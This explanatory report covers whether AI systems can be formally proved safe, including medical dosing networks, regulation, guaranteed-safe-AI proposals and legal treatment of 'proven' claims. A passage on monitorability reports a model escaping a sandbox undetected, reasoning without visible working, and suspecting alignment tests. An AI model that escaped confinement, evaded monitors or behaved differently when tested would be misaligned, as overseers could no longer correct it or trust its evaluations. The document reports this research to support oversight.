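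The manufacturer then describes the context of use, which covers the model's role in answering the question and the other evidence used with it. For example, a proof might replace overdose tests of the dosing software, while the manufacturer still tests the motor and tubing.

Model risk, which comes next, is the possibility that a wrong result leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It depends on how serious the harm would be and how heavily the decision relies on the model. A vancomycin overdose is serious in any case, but model risk is higher if the proof replaces every overdose test than if the manufacturer keeps some.

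In the remaining steps, the manufacturer matches the evidence to that risk. It chooses what evidence to collect, sets a target for its quality and explains why it should be enough, ideally after asking the FDA for comments on the plan. It then carries out the work, judges whether the results are good enough and writes a report. Pathmanathan illustrates the quality levels with bench tests on one sample, on several samples or on enough samples for a statistical conclusion. The developer of a drug model could use similar levels, such as comparing its predictions with blood tests from five patients, or from several hundred with different degrees of kidney function.

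The guidance also separates verification, which means checking that the developer implemented the model correctly, from validation, which means checking that the model represents the real world accurately. Under these definitions, a formal proof is a strong form of verification but provides no validation, so a manufacturer that submits only a proof still lacks the evidence of real-world accuracy that the FDA also looks for.

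### Safety cases for infusion pumps

A safety case could combine the two kinds of evidence. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times. In its 2014 guidance on these pumps, the agency recommends that applications include a safety case.

A proof about the dosing network would support one branch of the safety case, the claim that the software never orders an overdose. Other branches would cover a wrongly entered drug concentration, an alarm that fails to sound, or a leaking tube. This layout lets a reviewer easily see which tests the proof might replace.

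FDA researchers have some experience with formal methods. In one project, which dealt with conventional software rather than machine learning, they worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a safety model of a generic infusion pump that manufacturers could adapt to check their own software.

### What Vancomycert proves

Vancomycert, the research system for dosing vancomycin with a proven ceiling on the drug's concentration, shows what a manufacturer could put into such an application. The patient model that Sirman and colleagues used gives the concentration at time t after a single oral dose D as

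C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

- kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug.
- kₑ is the rate at which the body eliminates it.
- V is the volume in which the drug spreads.

The concentration peaks at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), where the formula simplifies to D · e^(−kₑt*)/V. The highest rise per unit of drug, written κ in the first section, is therefore e^(−kₑt*)/V.

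Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, V is 50 liters and the body eliminates half of the drug every 12 hours, which makes kₑ about 0.058 per hour. The peak then comes after about three hours, and κ is about 0.0168 per liter. If the ceiling is 40 mg per liter and the current concentration is 20 mg per liter, the network's dose is limited to about 1,190 mg.

Sirman and colleagues divided the proof between two programs. The verifier Marabou checked that the network's dose always stays under the ceiling. The proof assistant Rocq then checked that any controller with this property keeps the modeled patient safe after every dose. Marabou could not have done the second check because it handles only linear conditions on a single decision. Tools that track a controller and its surroundings over time also fall short because their approximation errors add up with each step.

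A language called Vehicle connects the two programs, so both work from the same specification. But it passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without checking. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou or in this connection could invalidate the proof. They hope Vehicle will eventually supply certificates.

The proof also assumes that the pump's software, which it does not cover, ignores every order below a tiny amount ε. For technical reasons, the specification has to require that the network's orders always be slightly above zero. When the concentration is within 1% of the ceiling, the specification therefore requires an order below ε, which the proof treats as zero.

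### Reading the definitions

Rocq checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but somebody has to check that the definitions describe the patient. The theorem in Vancomycert allows a patient to start treatment with vancomycin already in the blood, and the network takes this into account when it chooses the first dose. But the definition of total concentration sums only the doses given since treatment began, so it leaves out the vancomycin that was already there.

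If the same patient starts at 30 mg per liter, the first dose may add as much as 10. Twelve hours later, 15 of the original 30 remain, plus about 6 from the first dose, so the true concentration is about 21. The definitions include only the 6, so they allow a second dose that adds as much as 34. About three hours after that dose, the true concentration would reach roughly 52, well above the ceiling of 40.

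The argument can be repaired by assuming that the network always receives a measured concentration, which includes all the drug in the blood, and that the patient is not still absorbing a dose from before the start. A regulator would want the corrected theorem and a product that measures the concentration before every dose.

Body weight causes a different problem. The specification covers patients from 50 to 100 kg, but each run of the verifier uses a single value of V. Vancomycin spreads through about 0.7 liters per kilogram of body weight, or 35 liters in a 50 kg patient. If the developer sets V to 50, the dose of 1,190 mg raises that patient's concentration by about 29 instead of 20, to 49.

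A hospital could rerun the verifier with each patient's own values, but it would first have to estimate them. The developer could instead use the largest κ that any eligible patient might have. One proof would then cover everyone, provided that each dose still peaks before the next, but a patient of 100 kg would get at most half the dose that the ceiling allows. The proof also treats kₑ as constant, although the drug can damage the kidneys that eliminate it.

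The model also has no hidden safety margin. It makes elimination exactly proportional to concentration, so the contributions of the separate doses add up. Sirman and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the sum an overestimate. Their reason is that the body eliminates drug faster when the concentration is higher, but proportional elimination already accounts for that.

The most basic gap is that the model is for a drug taken by mouth. The gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so doctors treat infections in the blood and organs by infusing it into a vein. The concentration then rises during the infusion and peaks when the infusion ends, which requires different equations and a new proof.

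For a product based on this research, a regulator would still need several kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence so far | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets the specification | A result from Marabou | A certificate, and a bound on rounding errors in the pump's computer |
| Meeting the specification keeps the modeled patient safe | A proof in Rocq | A version that counts the drug present at the start |
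| Real patients behave like the model | A standard simplified model | A model of infusion into a vein, compared with blood tests from many patients |
| The pump gives the dose that the network orders | None | Tests of the sensor, software and motor |
| The treatment cures infections | None, since nobody has evaluated the network | A clinical trial that also measures kidney damage |

The proof could reduce the work in the first two rows. In the last row, it might instead give an ethics committee more confidence that the trial would not expose patients to an overdose.

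### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence. Manufacturers can assess the lowest-risk devices themselves, but most other devices need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. The highest risk class, class III, includes closed-loop systems such as a pump that measures a patient's drug level and adjusts the dose itself. Software must work repeatably, reliably and as intended, and developers must verify and validate it. The regulation does not specify how much weight a formal proof should carry.

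The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system automatically counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment and is either a medical device or a safety component of one. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, and manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protected against attacks, including inputs altered to cause mistakes.

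A proof can address robustness more directly than accuracy. Suppose the pump's sensor can be wrong by up to 3 mg per liter in either direction. The manufacturer could extend the specification to

c + κ · f(c + e) ≤ 40, for every c from 0 to 40 and every error e from −3 to 3.

The network now receives the reading c + e, while the patient's true concentration is c. To meet this condition, it must allow for a reading that is 3 too low, so it must stop dosing once the reading reaches 37. Proving that it meets the condition would show that a known measurement error cannot cause an overdose in the modeled patient.

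The EU postponed these duties because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, they will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2028. A manufacturer that follows a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. By October 2026 these bodies had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to prove robustness, but following it does not give manufacturers this presumption.

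The two sets of rules may also overlap less in future, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product laws already protect people equally well. Until it does, the maker of a dosing system has to prepare for both.

### Trust in stages in Utah

An authority can also start with little trust and extend it as evidence arrives. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on an AI system from the company Nolla Health that writes prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

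1. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. A physician then checks a sample once a week.

The sample size at each stage limits what it can show. If physicians approved all of the first 100 prescriptions, the company could say with 95% confidence that they would reject fewer than about 3% of similar ones. That would be better than the company's earlier reported result, in which clinicians agreed with just over 96% of the system's recommendations. Even 600 patients without a serious reaction would show only, with the same confidence, that such reactions affect fewer than about one patient in 200.

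Utah therefore also limits how much harm a mistake can do. The pilot covers only adults without severe acne and only topical treatments. The company says the system can choose only from pre-approved treatment plans. A developer could prove that the software obeys this limit, or enforce it with a simple check that blocks any other prescription. The physicians' reviews address whether the system chooses the right treatment from the list, which such a proof would not show.

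The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with the company, relaxes certain state rules for 12 months. It disclaims any endorsement of the product and bars the company from implying one in its advertising. The company also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system's outputs cause.

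An earlier Utah pilot drew objections despite its staged review. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April. For the acne pilot, Nolla Health worked with the board before the launch.

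What role the FDA should play is also unclear. According to Dinsmore, the agency declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the issue was outside its purview. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If the acne system is a medical device under federal law, it may need the FDA's permission as well as Utah's.

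## Can a general-purpose AI system be proved safe?

A dosing network has five inputs and one output, and doctors can name a concentration it must not exceed. A general-purpose AI system, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts almost any text and may respond with medical advice, a computer program or a series of actions on someone's computer. Nobody has proved such a system safe in any broad sense. Some prominent researchers still argue that developers of the most powerful systems should have to provide mathematical guarantees, and that AI will make the proofs practical.

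### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing can find dangerous behavior but can't show that none remains. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

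Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The vancomycin system has all three: equations that model the drug in the body, a ceiling on its concentration, and two programs that check the proof. The equations allow a specification to limit what happens to the modeled patient, rather than only the dose.

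Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
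| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes a guarantee as strong only if its verifier reaches level 8 or above, and places standardized tests at level 2. Grading each part of a guarantee separately helps an authority because a high grade for one part could otherwise hide a low grade for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is a sound proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

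The researchers also show how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee, even when the proof is perfect. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps implies that the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% for an AI agent that takes 1,000 steps and about 37% for one that takes 10,000.

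### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than people. No AI can prove a false theorem, however capable it is, and a small, simple program can check its proofs. People could therefore use an AI's work without trusting the AI.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems first discover useful algorithms, then rewrite them as ordinary code that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware runs only code that has a valid proof. People remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They compare the result to drug approval, except that the chips would enforce the rules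 automatically.

The plan avoids the hardest verification problem by keeping the network out of the product, but it still needs specifications. To stop bioterrorism, Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to reject any biochemical design that is not provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. It is much easier to prove that a DNA synthesizer will never make a sequence on a given list, but that proof covers only the pathogens on the list.

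### What ARIA has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million program, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally planned to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

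Ammann, the new director, revised those aims in a May 2026 program thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building open-source tools for modeling and proof. It also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the program's first application. The program ends in late 2027.

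The only project ARIA features on its website concerns the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses, which it is now developing with companies. This work lays the foundation for a guaranteed system, but the team has not yet put one into service. ARIA attributes its change of course to the speed of AI progress and to politics, so the change is not evidence that the proofs failed. But the gatekeeper has still not been demonstrated on the large scale that was supposed to persuade regulators.

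### Specifying harm and modeling the world

Suppose a specification forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether "take two more tablets" is harmful depends on how many the user has already taken. The developer could instead forbid advice the system believes is harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are difficult to extract from a network. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system is optimized to reduce that number.

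Dalrymple and colleagues reply that safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can require that a car hit nobody, even though they can't define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. This works when harm is a physical event that the model includes, but a chatbot's advice does harm later, through what readers do with it. The researchers also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal too. That is a fair defense of their research, but it doesn't help a regulator judge a claim that a chatbot has been proved harmless.

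Others doubt that the world model is feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that a provably safe design might need an impossible amount of computation. New physics is probably a smaller problem than human behavior, since current theories describe computers and car brakes very well but people are much harder to predict.

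The proposal accounts for human behavior by defining a set of things people might do and requiring the verifier to check every one. If the set omits things people actually do, the guarantee may fail in practice. If it includes using the system's answer to poison someone, refusing to answer may be the only provably safe response to a question about drug doses.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because an authority can check written assumptions. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because a model accurate enough to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough to verify everything the system might do.

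### Understanding the network

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the biggest language models have thousands of times as many. Some researchers hoped to get around this size limit through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by identifying the parts that produce it. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on it to turn what networks have learned into code that a verifier can check.

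Two leading groups have since moved away from complete explanations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand its models' mechanisms, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey gives practical reasons: the company needs to catch and investigate misbehavior now, and its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith et al. describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

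In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, explaining most neurons is not enough for a proof, which has to rule out every input on which the remaining neurons could cause a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to understand the network, because their verifier may check each output instead, as the controllers for trains and cars in earlier sections do. The size of the network then doesn't matter, but the verifier still needs a specification and a world model that cover whatever the network proposes.

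### Does deep learning rule out guarantees?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't test deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, the way they test cars or drugs. Regulators can learn about slower crashes from a crash test at 50 km/h because the same physics applies to both. No comparable theory connects a network's test answers to its answers on new inputs. A talking toy might pass a safety test by refusing requests that contain the word "help", if every dangerous request in the test happens to contain it. The toy might then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using that word.

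Some critics reject formal verification as a remedy because it is mathematically intractable. They give the example of proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter, which they say is an NP-complete problem. But verification tools solve many such problems for smaller networks in practice. A developer could also add a few lines of code that capitalize the first letter of every sentence, then prove those lines correct without analyzing the model. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that some properties are hard to prove about the network itself.

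For small networks, a proof can extend a test result to inputs that weren't tested. For example, if a verifier shows that a network's estimate of a bearing's remaining life never rises as vibration increases, the estimate from a test at one vibration level is an upper limit on the estimates at all higher levels.

Statistical guarantees also work without a causal theory, provided the system is fixed and is tested on a random sample from the population it will serve. The FDA judged the eye test IDx-DR in roughly this way. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers adjust their models until they pass a benchmark, but this objection applies to a reused test rather than a fresh sample.

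Their argument is much stronger for chatbots. Users keep finding new tasks for them, and attackers search for requests that cause failures, so past requests are not a representative sample of future ones. For high-risk uses, including medical devices, the researchers want a human to oversee every decision, however well the system performs. Applied strictly, that rule would prohibit IDx-DR, which refers patients without a clinician reading the image.

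### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

AI now writes long proofs that a computer can check, which was part of Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this to make verification mainstream, because the proof checker rejects every invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines and show that the programs handle any input of up to 64 MB without failing. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

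Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof. That is acceptable if the checker is sound, but someone still has to read the specifications. In this project, software derived the specifications from existing tests that run a program on random data to check whether it crashes. This was possible because almost every program should avoid crashing. Specifications for a property specific to one product, such as giving the right dose, can't be derived this way.

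A developer who wants a program to sort a list of patients by age might specify that the ages in the output must never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and an AI could prove it in seconds. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same patients as the input. If one AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, a proof checker may accept all three even though the program is useless.

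Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the sorting example supports their conclusion. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by looking for cases in which two proposed versions give different results, so that people can decide which one they meant.

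### Proving what surrounds the model

Cheap proofs are most useful for the conventional software around a model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent send email, but only to a list A of approved addresses. Every message passes through a small program g. The specification is

for every output y of the model, g(y) is either no message or a message to an address in A.

The proof covers every y, so it holds even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker controls it. Nobody has to examine the model's weights, and a new version of the model doesn't invalidate the proof.

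| Claim | What it requires | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| The model never gives harmful advice | A definition of harm and a model of its readers | No |
| The agent emails only approved addresses | A proof about the program that sends the messages | Yes |
| Programs in separate compartments cannot interfere with each other | A proof about the operating system | Yes, for small systems |
| A chip runs only code that carries a valid proof | Proofs about the chip, and protection against tampering | Partly |

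Experience with such proofs is encouraging. Ammann cites a US military research program in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behavior.

These proofs also don't cover what an agent does within its permissions. The email agent could send a false invoice to an approved address. An agent with permission to change a company's software could insert a security hole without exceeding its permissions. A developer who has proved such limits can accurately say that the agent is confined to certain actions, but that is a much narrower claim than saying the agent is safe.

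### When tests become less informative

Confinement matters more if people can't tell what a model will do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

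One such property is that models write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex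 actions.

Models may also recognize when they are being tested. In one AISI evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, a check for unwanted behavior, in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a statistical guarantee based on 3,000 clean results may not hold in actual use. The proof about the email program doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every output whether or not the model suspects a test. Developers and regulators therefore have a growing reason to want proofs about sandboxes and permissions, although nobody can yet provide such a proof about the model's behavior.

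### Would frontier AI laws credit a proof?

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on evaluations and on powers to stop dangerous models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but Stanovsky and colleagues criticize it for leaving the scientific measurements vague. Britain's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform technical standards, but is not seeking to mandate requirements. Such standards could specify which proofs about sandboxes count as evidence.

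*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a US law that would require risk assessments and outside testing. A developer could include a proof about its sandbox in such an assessment, and the evaluators would have to decide how much weight to give it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might then use a proof to dispute one of the ways the government says the catastrophe could happen.

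Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If a law prohibits a system because of what it can do, a proof that the system is safely confined would probably not make it legal.

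## How do courts and consumer-protection agencies test such claims?

Lawmakers are still working out how AI laws should treat proofs, but older laws on advertising, evidence and injury already apply to them. A consumer-protection agency may ask whether the word "proven" misled buyers. A judge may have to decide whether a jury can hear about the proof, and an injured person may claim damages despite it. Courts have rarely had to consider proofs about neural networks, so the best guide is how they have treated other claims, machines and products.

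### Was the claim misleading?

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising and can act before a product hurts anyone. The FTC explains in a plain-language guide that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a claim, meaning objective evidence, before the advertisement runs. An advertiser without such evidence breaks the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true.

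ANA (2024), a training handout from the Association of National Advertisers, lists six factors that determine how much evidence is reasonable. They are the type of product, the type of claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the ease of collecting evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and the amount of evidence experts in the field expect. The experts' view usually matters most.

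Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, a company that says it has a particular kind of evidence, as in "tests prove," must have at least the level of support it advertises. Preston's survey of FTC orders, *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, puts false claims of "cited proof" in a separate category from claims that merely cite evidence.

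If the infusion pump's manufacturer advertised it as "mathematically proven never to overdose", it would need to have completed the proof before the advertisement appeared. Safe results on 3,000 recorded patient states might support the words "tested on 3,000 patient records", but not this claim. The sellers of the VIPER microprocessor would have broken this rule, because they advertised a proof that nobody had completed.

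A completed proof may not be enough. According to the policy statement, an advertiser needs the amount and type of evidence that the advertisement actually communicates to consumers, which can be more than it expressly claims. If hospital buyers think "never to overdose" covers a faulty motor or a bag with the wrong concentration, the manufacturer needs evidence about those too. A survey of how buyers understand the claim could therefore decide the case, even if nobody disputes the proof.

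### Accuracy figures and the suits against OpenAI

The FTC has applied its rule to claims about AI accuracy. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that independent tests found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and that the developers had trained the underlying model only for academic writing. A company would make a similar mistake if its proof about a dosing network covered only patients up to 100 kg and it advertised the result for all adults.

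In September 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over claims of much smaller error rates. The Dallas company sells generative AI that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The company's advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations (false statements made with confidence) below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. Healthcare Dive reports that the attorney general called these figures "likely inaccurate".

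If the advertised rate refers to errors per summary, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support it with 95% confidence. At five minutes each, that would take reviewers about 25,000 hours. Even if the rate was correct, the 5.4 million summaries could contain up to 54 severe errors.

The settlement did not establish the true rate. Pieces vigorously denied wrongdoing and insisted that its figure was accurate, according to HIPAA Journal. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces stressed that the settlement was not financial. For five years, the company must explain in its advertising what its metrics mean. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an independent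 auditor substantiate the metrics.

A regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer that claims provable safety to publish its specification and assumptions in plain language and to have an outside laboratory check the certificate. Buyers could learn from the publication what the manufacturer claims to have proved, but not whether the proof is correct. A laboratory could confirm the proof, but without the publication buyers might not know that it covers only one hazard.

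The largest current cases concern a much vaguer claim. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

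Bernard and Hendrix report that, besides citing statements that contain the word "safe", the states accuse OpenAI of creating a façade of safety through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and its app's age rating. By the same reasoning, a company could mislead buyers by displaying a sound theorem about a small part of a product next to a picture of the whole product.

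A narrow proof would hardly help OpenAI's defense, because proving that an agent can email only approved addresses does not show whether a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. A court that issued such an order would have to decide what counts as a demonstration. Requiring a mathematical proof would amount to a ban, because no one can yet produce one. If the court accepted test results instead, it would have to decide how many are enough.

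### May a jury hear about the proof?

A manufacturer that wants to use a proof at trial in a US federal court would normally call an expert to explain it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the manufacturer must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

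In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging whether a method is reliable. It later extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts. The factors are a guide rather than a checklist, and a verifier does well on most of them:

| *Daubert* factor | In favor of a verifier | Question for the other side to raise |
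|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Researchers run an annual competition and have built problems with known answers | Did the tests include the operations this network uses? |
| Peer review and publication | Researchers have published the main methods | Did the manufacturer modify the tool? |
| Error rate and standards | The 2026 winner had one incorrect result on 3,373 problems | Could other errors have gone unnoticed? |
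| General acceptance | Researchers widely accept proof by bounds and case splitting | Do safety engineers accept it for this purpose? |

A single error rate could mislead a court because verifiers' errors are systematic, unlike a laboratory's occasional mix-up of two samples. A bug in one operation can make every proof about a certain type of network unreliable, as in the two leading tools that shared a faulty software library. An expert who quotes an error rate of one in 3,373 should therefore also show that the tool handles the network in question correctly.

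A certificate simplifies the question because the opposing expert can check its arithmetic with a separate program. The two sides can then argue about whether the inequalities describe the real product instead of arguing about the verifier's record.

The last condition of Rule 702, reliable application to the facts, is probably the hardest to meet. If the injured patient weighed 104 kg and the proof covers only patients up to 100 kg, the proof does not apply to that patient. Even for an 80 kg patient, an expert could testify that the modeled network never orders a dose above the ceiling, but not that the pump never delivered one. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert opinion when the gap between the opinion and the data is too large.

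A judge can admit part of an expert's evidence and exclude the rest. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida partly granted and partly denied each side's motion to exclude evidence. A judge could similarly let an expert explain a theorem but bar the expert from calling the product "proven safe".

### Machine output without an expert

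The rules are less clear if the manufacturer has a technician present a printout with the word "proved" instead of calling an expert. Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts, and the technician may know nothing about how the verifier works. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original text, which would have applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert.

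The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought no rule was needed yet, while others said prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. The committee revised the text but did not recommend it, and arranged for specialists to examine it in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

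The revision might also have excluded verifiers, which the original wording would have covered. The new text covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The dosing network clearly fits this definition, but a verifier that calculates whether a formula holds may not.

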